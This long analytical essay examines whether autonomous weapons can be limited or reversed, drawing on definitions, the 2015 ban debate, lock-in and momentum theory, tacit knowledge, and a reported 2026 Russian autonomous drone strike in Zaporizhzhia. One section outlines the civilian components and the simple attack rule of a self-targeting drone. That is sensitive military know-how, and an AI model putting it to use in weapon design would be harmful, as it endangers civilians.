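# Whether the spread of autonomous weapons can still be reversed

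## What is claimed, and what would have to be reversed

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once a person activates it, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Armed forces have relied on simple kinds for decades, mainly mines and the automatic guns that protect warships from missiles. Most of the current debate is about newer kinds, which move around, search an area and can attack vehicles or people. Governments have discussed limits since 2014 under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In November 2026, Anews reported, the parties gave their experts another two years and left open whether any resulting rules will be binding.

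Some people think it is too late to limit autonomous weapons, because the weapons are coming whatever anyone decides, because no state will be able to give them up once it has them, or both. How plausible these claims are depends a good deal on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

### Which weapons count

Autonomous weapons are usually defined by what they do. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, gives a full definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). A person activates the weapon, which then attacks when readings from its sensors (heat, shape, speed, weight, a radar signal) match a general "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The software may use artificial intelligence but need not. The ICRC (2026) has since explained its concern that the user therefore cannot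 determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where.

The American definition is close to this one. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator".

A remotely flown drone falls outside both definitions if its pilot chooses each target and decides when to fire. The drone may navigate by itself for hours, but autonomy in navigation does not count under the ICRC's definition.

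A homing missile usually falls outside too. A person picks the target, and software steers the missile over the last stretch, which is called terminal guidance. The Department of Defense classes this as semi-autonomous, but the distinction is harder to draw for missiles that lock on to a target only after launch. For these, the Department relies on tactics and procedures to make it likely that the seeker will find only the targets the operator intended. Under its rules, choosing a particular formation of tanks counts as selecting a target, but choosing a model of tank does not. The same missile could therefore be semi-autonomous when a crew fires it at a column that a scout has just reported, and autonomous when the crew sends it to find any tank of a given model.

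The ICRC treats mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, since a footstep or a passing hull sets them off and nobody chooses the victim, but the American directive does not cover them. A ship's anti-missile gun, or close-in weapon system, is autonomous under both definitions because it detects an incoming missile and fires at it, while a sailor watches and can call off the attack. The Department exempts supervised defensive guns like this from the review it requires for most other autonomous weapons, in which three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before fielding.

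People in the field describe the human part in all this by reference to a "loop":

- **In the loop:** a person approves each attack, as the pilot of a remotely flown armed drone does.
- **On the loop:** the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can veto, as with the ship's gun.
- **Out of the loop:** no person can intervene after launch. Israel's Harpy drone is an example. It can loiter over an area for several hours, searching for enemy radars and destroying those it finds, according to the Arms Control Association's *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*.

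So a supervised weapon can still be autonomous, and one weapon can occupy more than one of these positions. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who campaigns for a ban, wrote in The Conversation that the Samsung sentry gun on the border between the two Koreas has an automatic mode in which it identifies and kills people up to four kilometres away. If he is right, changing a setting can be enough to take the person out of the loop.

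Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that the usual definition is too broad for most purposes because it groups landmines and missile interceptors with armed drones that seek out targets. But they find the stricter alternatives worse. Britain's Ministry of Defence used to reserve the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which let it declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no plans for any. Under such a definition, there is nothing yet to reverse. Under the broad one, autonomous weapons have existed for generations, and anyone who calls them inevitable needs to specify which ones. The broad definition is still more useful for studying reversal because it includes landmines, which states have destroyed by the million.

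Most use of autonomous weapons has been narrow so far. The ICRC found in 2025 that armed forces generally aimed them at missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians were present, and that a person supervised almost all of them in real time. It also saw the range of targets widening. Reports that such weapons have hunted people without supervision, including an alleged Russian strike at Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, remain unproven.

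### Arrival and return

To call autonomous weapons inevitable is to claim that they will be built and used whatever anyone decides. To call their spread irreversible is to claim that states that have built and used them cannot give them up, or could do so only through sacrifices none will make. Either claim can be true without the other. Walsh noted that China and the United States had both developed blinding lasers before an international ban took effect in 1998, and in 2015 he could find no battlefield where anyone was using them. A prediction that blinding lasers were inevitable would have been right about their development but wrong about their use in war. Conversely, an arms race would be irreversible without being inevitable if any one government could decline to start it but none could leave it afterwards.

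Claims of inevitability also tend to conflate autonomous weapons with military automation in general. *Terminator Ethics* (2015), an essay on whether to ban such weapons, ties their development to a "widespread and inevitable trend of military robotization". Even if that trend is inevitable, an army could automate its supply lines, scouting and bomb disposal and still have a person approve every attack.

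"Reversal" needs the same care, because there are at least four things that someone might hope to reverse.

**Knowledge** of how to build autonomous weapons will not be removed from the world. Robotistry's *A Few Thoughts on "Killer Robots"*, written by a roboticist, points out that the hard research problem, deciding when to fire, can be studied without a gun. An autonomous car has the goal of not hitting pedestrians, and reversing that goal would make it a killer robot. No serious proposal for a ban depends on removing this knowledge. States have prohibited chemical weapons even though chemists know how to make nerve agents.

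**The stock of autonomous weapons** would be harder to inspect than a stock of landmines. By Walsh's figure, states have destroyed 46 million anti-personnel mines since the Ottawa Treaty banned them, and inspectors can count mines. But where autonomy lies in software, two drones with the same hardware can differ only in the programs loaded onto them, and a state that deletes a program can load it again.

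**Use** can shrink while the stock of weapons stays the same. The ICRC described armed forces that own weapons capable of firing unsupervised but choose to supervise them, fix them in place or keep them away from civilians. Use can also continue when stocks shrink. Armed groups improvise roadside bombs even though a treaty bans anti-personnel mines, as the roboticist also observed.

**Habits and doctrine** are the training, procedures and official guidance that tell soldiers how to fight with what they have. These can change quickly on paper. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its guidance on choosing targets, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. The revised guidance says that a human in the loop currently initiates actions, and describes future systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. It adds that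 the speed of war and rivals' progress may force the United States to adopt completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. On June 5 President Trump ordered a rewrite of the 2023 directive, as the Arms Control Association reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, and within weeks specialists were arguing over the directive's definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for only updating them. A later president could order another rewrite, but rebuilding the trained workforce and working routines behind an older rule would take longer.

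Much confusion comes from taking what is true of one of these and applying it to another. Nobody can erase the knowledge of how to make autonomous weapons, but that is very weak evidence about whether armies will field them in large numbers. States have destroyed stocks of banned weapons before, but a state that keeps the knowledge, the commercial parts and a doctrine that relies on the weapon can rebuild what it scrapped. It also matters whose behaviour is in question, because a rule that restrains the major armies may do nothing to stop an insurgent with a workshop.

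### The exchange of 2015

Both claims were already being made in the summer of 2015. On July 28, researchers released the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) at the opening of an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, and has since gathered more than 34,000 signatures.

The signatories argued that autonomous weapons would be feasible within years. Unlike nuclear weapons, these need no costly or rare materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them, and sooner or later they would reach the black market, terrorists and dictators. The signatories also argued that the weapons suit assassination, repression and the killing of a chosen ethnic group. If any major military power pushed ahead, they warned, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". They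 thought the race could still be prevented, but people often quote those two words without the "if", which reverses the meaning. The signatories asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". That wording excludes defensive guns, and they also excluded cruise missiles and drones whose human pilots make all the targeting decisions. They cited the agreements against chemical, biological and blinding laser weapons as precedents.

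According to the letter, the weapons are so dangerous because they are cheap, but their low price would also make a ban hard to enforce. Ackerman (2015) raised this problem in reply. In *We should not ban ‘Killer Robots,’ and here’s why*, he wrote that "we're not going to be able to prevent them from existing" and that the task was therefore to make them ethical. Evan Ackerman, an editor at the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, had already opposed a pre-emptive ban in *Human Rights Watch is Apparently Terrified of Military Robots*.

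He argued that trying to stop these weapons is futile and that developing them could be beneficial. In his view, there are almost no barriers to building such a robot, and the commercial market wants the same things as a military buyer, namely small drones with more endurance, more autonomy and bigger payloads. Nobody will stop that research because, as Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn’t Ban Killer Robots* relayed the point, everybody wants delivery drones. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* quotes him at length on the benefits. He argued that rules of engagement come down to questions that sensors can answer, such as whether the target has a weapon, is pointing it at you or has fired it, and that a robot might come to apply such rules as well as a soldier or better. By his reasoning, you should let a self-driving car drive even if it were only 5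 percent safer than you are, and if armed robots could reduce casualties, there may be a duty to develop them. He blamed the remaining harm on the people who decide to use a technology, and thought it pointless to blame the technology.

The writer at Vice answered the two halves of the argument separately. On futility, he noted that even if a ban would fail, its failure is not an argument for the weapons. On benefit, he remarked that software able to tell a fighter from a civilian could also advise a human soldier, and that it spares civilians only if its programmers and commanders want them spared. His remark about benefit seems to me the most damaging objection to Ackerman, because the signatories feared buyers who would not want civilians spared. George Dvorsky, who had signed the letter, complained in Gizmodo that Ackerman had skipped the words "beyond meaningful human control" and defended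 robots that nobody had proposed to ban. The roboticist at Robotistry doubted that those words could define what to ban, since nobody had a way to measure how much control is meaningful.

Three of the letter's backers, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Walsh, answered Ackerman jointly. Walsh also replied in The Conversation to another critic, the philosopher Jai Galliott, who had called United Nations bans virtually useless and had said that autonomous weapons of the disputed kind already existed. Walsh replied that this did not rule out a ban, because mines and blinding lasers also existed before states banned them. He argued that stigma had limited the use of chemical weapons and cluster munitions, even though some states had broken the bans or stayed outside them. He also asked what endpoint the opponents of a ban had in mind.

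Neither camp thinks the knowledge can be suppressed, but they disagree about what a ban is for. Ackerman judged a ban by whether anyone, anywhere, could still build the weapon, a test it fails. Walsh looked at how many weapons states make and how freely they use them, and by that standard an imperfect ban can be well worth having. His precedents support this narrower point, but they do not show that states would accept the same limits on a weapon that they expect to need and that can be built from parts on open sale.

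Russell has since given up the premise that the weapons lie in the future. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2022 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, he wrote that they exist and that some forces are already using them. He still wants the ban, but it would now have to contain or reverse the spread of these weapons rather than prevent it. Whether that can be done depends on what is pushing armies to remove the person from the decision, how strong each of those pressures actually is, and what could stop or reverse the change in stockpiles, use and doctrine.

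## How a technology becomes hard to give up

### Momentum

The historian Thomas Hughes used the term technological momentum for the resistance to change that a technical system gains as money, skills and institutions build up around it. One of his early cases was the German chemical industry. Shortly before the First World War, the firm BASF began making ammonia on a large scale by combining nitrogen with hydrogen at high pressure, and wartime demand for explosives led it to build huge plants. After the war it looked for other uses for the plants and for its engineers, who had spent their careers on high-pressure hydrogen. It moved on to methanol and then to making petrol from coal, which could not compete on price with natural oil. In 1933 IG Farben, the combine that BASF had helped to form, obtained a price guarantee from the Nazi government for its petrol. At each step the firm had more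 to lose by stopping, though none of the steps was technically necessary.

Hughes thought momentum could be overcome. He found that nervous small-town councils in Victorian England had delayed electrification for many years, when it was still a young system. American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve* reports that episodes like this convinced him that people can tame technology. His example of a mature system was the American car industry, which turned to smaller and cleaner cars after the 1973 oil embargo, under pressure from both foreign competitors and new laws. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, cites a stricter view, that only extreme outside conditions such as war, an oil crisis or government interference will change the course of a mature system.

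Ritchie points out that a nuclear weapons complex keeps its momentum only if people continue to fund programmes, refurbish sites and train recruits. The United States did less of this in the 1990s. Senior officials lost interest after the Soviet Union collapsed, officers saw less reason to pursue a nuclear career, and the Department of Defense abolished or downgraded posts that dealt with nuclear policy. Alarmed critics called this "structural disarmament", although nobody had decided to disarm, and the government eventually stepped in to stop the decline. It could do so because the weapons, the laboratories and many of the experts were still there.

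Technological determinism is a much stronger claim than momentum. MacKenzie (1996), in *Knowing Machines*, describes it as the idea that technology develops through an internal dynamic, independent of society. A related idea is that technology determines what society looks like. The publisher of Smith's collection *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994) introduces the debate with the standard quotation, Karl Marx's remark that "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord". Few historians of technology are determinists now, but MacKenzie thought the idea still shaped how everyone else talked about technology.

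The essay *technological inevitability* (2008) rejects determinism because some technologies never developed fully, such as the water mill in the ancient world and the Betamax video recorder. But water mills did spread centuries later, and Betamax lost to another machine for recording television at home. Both cases suggest that people influence when a technology spreads and in what form. They leave open whether people can stop it altogether. Timing and form still matter a great deal for weapons. An autonomous weapon that attacks only incoming missiles is very different from one that hunts people, even if the same advances in computing made both possible.

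Hughes's position lies between determinism and the view that society can shape technology as it likes. As *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) summarises it, a technology's course depends on social pressures as well as on what the science and materials allow. Society has most influence while the system is young. Later the system has its own factories, experts and political allies, which make it harder to change.

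Governments face a dilemma about when to act, which David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people could change it easily, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. Autonomous weapons fit this pattern imperfectly, because campaigners were already describing the harms in 2015. But predicted harm is easier to dismiss than documented harm, which can come only from wars in which armies have already bought the weapons and trained with them. Collingridge advised choosing options that are easy to correct. An army that followed his advice might keep training operators and fitting radio links even while it bought autonomous weapons, so that it could still go back to human control.

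### Lock-in as a rising price

The economist W. Brian Arthur built a simple model that helps show how hard it becomes to go back once a technology has spread. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) begins with an island where everyone acquires a car at about the same time and no rule says which side of the road to use. Each side becomes more attractive as more drivers choose it. At first drivers use both, but once chance has put one side well ahead, everyone else joins them. Nobody could have predicted which side would win, and it need not be the better one. Once everyone uses the same side, offering a few drivers a small reward to switch would achieve nothing.

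Sweden was nevertheless able to move all its traffic from the left to the right on a single day in September 1967, because its government could order every driver to switch at once. No government has that authority over the states that buy weapons, so Arthur's more general model, in which buyers choose one after another, is more useful here.

Arthur's model has two competing technologies, A and B. He had civilian examples in mind, such as steam and petrol cars, but here A stands for autonomous weapons and B for weapons that a person guides. Armies buy in random order, once each. Some initially prefer A and others B. Each purchase makes the chosen technology more valuable to the next buyer, because earlier users' experience helps improve it.

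An army that prefers B will still switch to A if A's lead is large enough. Let g be how much more B is worth to the army than A before anyone has bought either, s the value that each earlier purchase adds to an option, and d A's lead, meaning the number of purchases of A minus the number of B. The lead is worth s·d to the army, so it switches once s·d exceeds g, or d exceeds g/s. If g is 10 and s is 0.5, it switches once the lead exceeds 20. From then on, the armies that preferred B also buy A, and the lead grows with every purchase.

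Now suppose other states try to bring such an army back to B by attaching a penalty to A, such as a sanction or a loss of reputation. The penalty must exceed A's advantage, which is s·d − g. (Arthur does not give this formula, but it follows from his model.) At a lead of 40, the penalty must exceed 0.5 × 40 − 10, or 10. At a lead of 100, it must exceed 40. In this model, then, the penalty needed rises with each purchase of A, but reversal remains possible in principle at any lead.

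The armies that liked A from the start are harder to persuade, since the penalty has to overcome their own preference as well. If they prefer A by 10, they will change only when the penalty exceeds s·d + 10, which is 60 at a lead of 100. A penalty that large would send every new buyer to B, and A's lead would shrink by one with each purchase. After a little more than 120 purchases, B would be more than 20 ahead. Even the armies that prefer A would then choose B without a penalty, so the penalty could be lifted. A penalty of 30 at the same lead would change nobody's choice, however long it lasted. Arthur made a similar point about subsidies, which do nothing for the losing technology if they are small and can drive out the dominant one if they are large. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), the published version of the model, likewise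 concluded that standard taxes and subsidies do not easily undo lock-in.

For weapons, the assumption most likely to fail is that popularity makes an option better. Unlike with petrol cars, the more widely armies use a weapon, the more reason their enemies have to counter it with decoys, camouflage or new defences. Suppose that each purchase of A or B adds 0.5 to that option's value through experience but subtracts 0.7 through countermeasures. Each purchase then lowers the option's value by 0.2, and an army that began by preferring A by 10 will switch to B once A leads by 50 purchases. Neither option can take over the market. Arthur found the same pattern for civilian technologies with diminishing returns, such as hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out.

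It is hard to say in general whether countermeasures outpace experience. The answer may differ for human-guided and autonomous weapons, because an enemy who jams radio links makes the former worse and the latter more attractive.

Arthur's simplest model also assumes that the two technologies improve separately. Autonomous and human-guided drones can share motors, airframes, cameras and even recognition software, so experience with one kind improves the other. If half of each improvement carries over, each purchase in A's lead is worth only 0.25, and the army in the example holds out until the lead reaches 40. This carryover weakens lock-in, but it also weakens a ban, because autonomous weapons would keep improving as long as armies bought human-guided ones.

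Arthur's buyers also choose once and keep what they bought, whereas an army that uses up its attack drones chooses again with every order, so it can return to B faster as well as move to A faster. Different buyers may also need different things. Arthur noted that two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared the market into the 1920s because mills had access to different grades of cotton. A navy defending its ships against missiles and an infantry patrol in a town could differ in the same way, so most ships could carry autonomous guns without infantry using autonomous weapons against people.

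On balance, I expect lock-in to be weaker for autonomous weapons than Arthur's basic model implies. But the model ignores that buyers are rivals and each cares what the others own, which could make lock-in stronger.

### Expectations that come true

In Arthur's basic model, buyers look only at what others have already bought. Real buyers also guess what others will buy next, and Arthur noted in 1989 that such expectations can make lock-in worse. The sociologist MacKenzie made expectations central to his account of technical change. He accepted that technologies often improve in a steady direction for decades, but argued that they do so partly because engineers, investors and customers expect them to.

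MacKenzie's clearest example is supercomputers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the industry broadly agreed on how fast the machines would improve, for example tenfold every five years. The designer of one machine, the ETA10, told MacKenzie that he had therefore decided to make it ten times as fast as its predecessor. Better chips would make it about four times as fast, so he used several processors at once to get the remaining factor of 2.5. Designers also avoided aiming much higher than the expected rate, because they thought that a much faster machine would cost too much and might not work. The prediction came true because the designers believed it and built their computers to match it.

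Missile accuracy is the more worrying example for weapons. Some people thought more accurate nuclear missiles were a bad idea, because a state that could hit its enemy's missiles in their silos might be tempted to strike first. MacKenzie wrote that many of these people felt unable to oppose greater accuracy because they assumed it was inevitable and that arms control could not stop it. He thought their failure to oppose it helped make it possible.

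This account is plausible, but MacKenzie does not say how large a factor it was. Armed forces had their own reasons to want accurate missiles and might have got them despite any opposition. He also notes that many predictions fail. In the 1960s, people widely expected airliners to keep getting faster, but speeds did not keep rising. Belief can help a technology advance, but only within the limits of physics and what people will pay for. Opponents of autonomous weapons could therefore help them spread by giving up early, even if continued opposition would probably have failed.

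### Can people forget how to build a weapon?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that even the knowledge needed to make an atomic bomb could be partly lost. This challenges the most familiar reason for thinking that the spread of a weapon can't be reversed, which is that nobody can forget how to make it. MacKenzie and Spinardi distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down, from tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, which people acquire by practice and cannot fully put into words. If bomb designers stopped work and trained no successors, their tacit knowledge would be lost when they died. A later generation could still build a bomb, but it would have to reinvent much of the work, and in that qualified sense the weapon would have been "uninvented".

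Part of the evidence comes from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The basic idea of the bomb was in place when the laboratory opened in 1943, and its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, had thought about six theorists could handle the theoretical problems. Within three years the technical staff numbered around 3,000, because turning the idea into a working bomb raised many practical difficulties. The two sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. Designers told them that a newcomer needed five years to become useful, MacKenzie reports in his book. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook on the subject and had given up.

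Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* examines attempts to copy the bomb. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, but they took four years to produce a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. British scientists who had worked on the American design also needed longer the second time.

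This evidence has limits. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country wrecked by war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. The two sociologists acknowledge that the American designers were resisting a ban on nuclear tests when some of them stressed how much their work depended on experience. They also accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude bomb reasonably quickly. Their case is strongest for advanced weapons, where small errors matter.

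Much of this argument does not apply to autonomous weapons, because their essential part is software. MacKenzie and Spinardi give a book or a computer program as an example of something far easier to copy than to create. Soviet scientists still had to build the bomb Fuchs described, but someone who copies a trained image-recognition program already has a working program and needs only a suitable computer and a drone to carry it. A state that dismissed all its programmers but kept one backup could field the same weapon again the following year.

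Some knowledge would still be lost without the programmers. The American nuclear weapons laboratories had design software of up to a million lines, but the designers insisted that it still needed human judgement. Recognition software needs judgement too, because somebody has to know in what light or weather it fails and how to retrain it when the enemy changes its camouflage. Without such people, an old copy would still recognise old targets but become less useful as those targets disappeared. However, civilian companies that make cars, cameras and delivery drones need many of the same skills. MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that civilian nuclear power could preserve some of the skills of bomb-making, and the overlap between civilian and military skills is probably much greater for recognition software.

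This is reasoning by analogy, but it suggests that uninvention would affect sophisticated autonomous weapons more than crude ones. An army might lose the ability to reliably tell one model of vehicle from another, or to coordinate many drones with its own troops. It could probably still build crude weapons that attack anything shaped like a vehicle, which are the kind campaigners have most reason to fear.

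Ritchie treats the irreversibility of disarmament as a matter of degree, depending on how difficult and expensive it would be to rearm, and he does not think any process can guarantee the highest degree. He also borrows a distinction between "weak" decline, in which people stop making or using a technology but leave everything else in place, and "strong" decline, in which the equipment, skills and institutions behind it have broken up so thoroughly that they would be very hard to reassemble. Deleting the targeting software from a fleet of drones would be weak decline. Strong decline is hard to imagine for autonomous weapons because they share so much with civilian products.

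Ritchie separates a state's capacity to rearm from its intention to do so. Since the capacity to make autonomous weapons would survive almost any ban, a lasting reversal would depend mainly on states not intending to rearm. There is some hope of this. Ritchie observes that Britain would find it extraordinarily difficult to make slavery legitimate again, although nothing technical prevents it. But that difficulty comes from a moral revulsion that took generations to form, and most governments do not yet feel anything like it about autonomous weapons.

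### Who says it is inevitable

If expectations help to shape what armies build, it matters who spreads them. In *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, Bächle and Bareis (2025) study autonomous weapons partly as things people imagine. People use the term for anything from drones to computer viruses, often without being clear about what the systems can do, and they fill the gaps with forecasts, war games and science fiction. The editors argue that these imagined futures affect the present by prompting investment, competition and new policies. They say critics contribute too, because ethical debate about killing machines also helps to fix what the public thinks the machines are. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a similar remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, that even if technology does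 not drive history, influential people's belief that it does has real consequences.

The story appeals to governments, companies and campaigners for different reasons. A government that says its rivals are forcing it to adopt autonomous weapons, as the Pentagon did in its targeting guidance of April 2026, does not have to defend the decision as its own. A company that sells such weapons benefits if every customer believes that all the others are about to buy. The story also adds urgency to campaigners' appeals, such as the 2015 letter warning of an arms race.

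The campaigners hope their warning will be what MacKenzie calls a self-negating prophecy, a prediction that helps prevent what it predicts. For example, he attributed the small number of deaths that computer failures had caused by the early 1990s partly to designers who thought computers dangerous and therefore fitted backups and mechanical safeguards. Such a warning works if people believe they can still do something about the danger. The risk is that they hear only that the danger is coming and react as the opponents of accurate missiles did.

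A prediction can serve somebody's interests and still be true. Studies of how people talk about autonomous weapons can explain why the claim that they are inevitable spreads so easily, but they cannot establish whether armies would want the weapons anyway. That depends on which pressures on armies would remain if nobody believed the claim. Jamming would remain a pressure, because it cuts the link between a drone and its pilot and so gives armies a reason to want drones that can operate without one. A general's claim that his rivals will soon have autonomous weapons is weaker evidence of a lasting pressure, because the rivals may be building them in response to the same claim about him.

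## How commercial AI reaches weapons, and whether suppliers can withhold it

Even if nobody thought autonomous weapons inevitable, armies would still face pressure to adopt them, because civilian companies already make most of what such a weapon needs and will keep improving it for their other customers, as Ackerman argued in 2015. If he is right, an army only has to obtain what the civilian market produces, and a supplier who objects can do little about it. Investigators in Ukraine have since taken apart several drones that appear to pick their own targets, so it is now possible to check how much of such a weapon is civilian.

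### The parts of a self-targeting drone

A drone that picks its own target needs a camera, an onboard computer, software that recognises objects, a way to find its position, and a rule for when to attack.

Some Russian weapons use ordinary cameras. The V2U, a small attack drone, has a light sensor made by Sony, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*. Ukrainian specialists also found a Chinese-made camera in the S-71M, a new cruise missile. It is one of 35 electronic components from the missile listed in ArmyInform's *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia’s New Monokhrom Missile* (2026).

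The drone's onboard computer runs the recognition software. Without it, the drone would have to send its video to a pilot or a larger computer on the ground, over a radio link that an enemy can jam. Investigators keep finding the Jetson Orin, a model that the American chip company Nvidia sells for robots and other machines that interpret video. The cheapest version costs $249, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

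International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* explains that developers train the recognition software on thousands of pictures labelled by category, such as "military truck" or "person". The trained software can mark the objects in a new picture and give each a label and a score for how well it matches. Farmers, carmakers and security firms use this kind of software, and anyone can download a version that recognises cars and people.

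But public photographs of trucks mostly show them on roads in good light. An army needs pictures of enemy vehicles in snow or under netting, taken from above with a cheap camera, and these come mainly from the war itself. According to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, an April 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Russian firm ZALA Aero reportedly improved its Lancet attack drone by retraining the software on larger and better sets of images. Another Russian firm, Kronshtadt, offers a system that lets a drone unit retrain its software on pictures from its own flights. Defenders can make old pictures less useful, as in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, where they have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition.

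Map matching lets the V2U navigate where jamming has made satellite navigation unreliable. The drone compares its camera view with stored photographs of the terrain, which commercial satellites can supply. A developer in IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* described a drone that can recognise a crossroads and use it to correct its position.

The rule that tells a drone when to attack can be very simple. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on technology, describes an operator who shows a drone what a warehouse looks like, sends it in a certain direction, and tells it to attack the first one it detects. A programmer could write such a rule in a few lines. A drone that inspects pipelines could carry all the other parts, and adding this rule makes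 the combination an autonomous weapon.

Making the rule reliable is much harder. Suppose the software checks ten pictures a second during a ten-minute search, or 6,000 pictures in all, and mistakes something harmless for a target once in every 10,000 pictures. The chance of at least one mistake during the search is 1 − 0.9999^6000, or about 45 percent. In practice it would be lower, because consecutive pictures look alike and the mistakes would cluster. An army can learn the software's real error rate only by flying the drone many times, in different weather and over the kind of ground where it will fight. Engineers also have to get the software, autopilot and warhead to work together on a cheap airframe. A civilian supplier can provide the camera, computer, training method and terrain photographs, but the army or its contractors have to provide the combat pictures and do the integration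 and testing.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On July 6, 2026, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. One failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksii Svirin, who was 41, and Roman Karpii, who was 48.

The New York Times reported on August 24 that this drone had selected its final target without a pilot. Its sources were Ukrainian air defence commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report on Russian drones, told the Times it was the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians while using fully autonomous targeting.

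According to the Ukrainian account, operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and as it approached, its software looked for objects that its developers had trained it to recognise, probably propane tanks, and chose one to hit. The three people died because the drone could not get around a building. There is no sign that the software mistook anyone for a target.

*NYT* (2026), a summary by the Russian news site Meduza, reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found Jetson Orin computers inside the drones and, because the contents were unencrypted, could view the stored terrain pictures and read the code. They said the code showed what kinds of object the drone would attack.

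The missing antenna and the radio silence indicate that nobody was flying the drone at the end. They do not prove that the software selected the target, because a missile flying to a point its crew chose in advance needs no antenna either. The code is much better evidence that it did, since a list of object types would be of little use to a weapon whose exact target a person had already chosen. But only the Ukrainian side is known to have examined the code. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that they were Jetson Orins, but this did not establish what software was on them. The Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

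Whether the drone counts as autonomous also depends on what its target was. A person chose the petrol station, and the software chose to strike the propane tank there. If the station was the target, the software only chose where to hit it, which is close to terminal guidance. If the tank was the target, the software selected it. The ICRC's definition fits the second reading better, because a match with a general profile triggered the attack and the operators did not know exactly which object the drone would hit. Головне в Україні's *NYT*, a Ukrainian summary of a companion report in the Times, says the software was trained to recognise various targets, including petrol stations themselves. If the drone could have picked a different station along its route, its autonomy is much harder to dispute.

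On the day the Times published its report, the news agency AFP wrote that there had "to date been no confirmed use of fully autonomous weapons". The story, carried by Hürriyet Daily News, covered a joint appeal by UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", namely the autonomous targeting of humans by machines. Their warning is compatible with the Ukrainian account, in which the drone aimed at a tank of gas. AFP's statement is harder to defend, because the same story says that some armies already use fully autonomous anti-missile systems on warships. AFP probably meant that nobody had confirmed the use of such weapons against people.

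Even that is disputed. A Ukrainian drone manufacturer told New Scientist that about two years ago ten quadcopters, instructed to destroy everything they encountered, flew towards the front line near Bakhmut and killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) repeats the claim with the caveat "if true". The claim may well be true, but the manufacturer has an interest in advertising what its drones can do.

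The Ukrainian account of Zaporizhzhia is probably correct. It is detailed, and before the attack Ukrainian specialists had found similar drones that had a camera and a small computer but no antenna. But almost all of the evidence comes from one side in the war, and the account shouldn't be called confirmed until somebody independent has examined the code. Examining such code may become harder. The investigators could read it only because the Russians had left it unencrypted, and they may encrypt it in future.

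### Other weapons with the same computer

Ukrainian investigators have linked the Jetson Orin to three other Russian weapons. The computer can run targeting software, but its presence in a weapon does not show how much of the targeting is automated.

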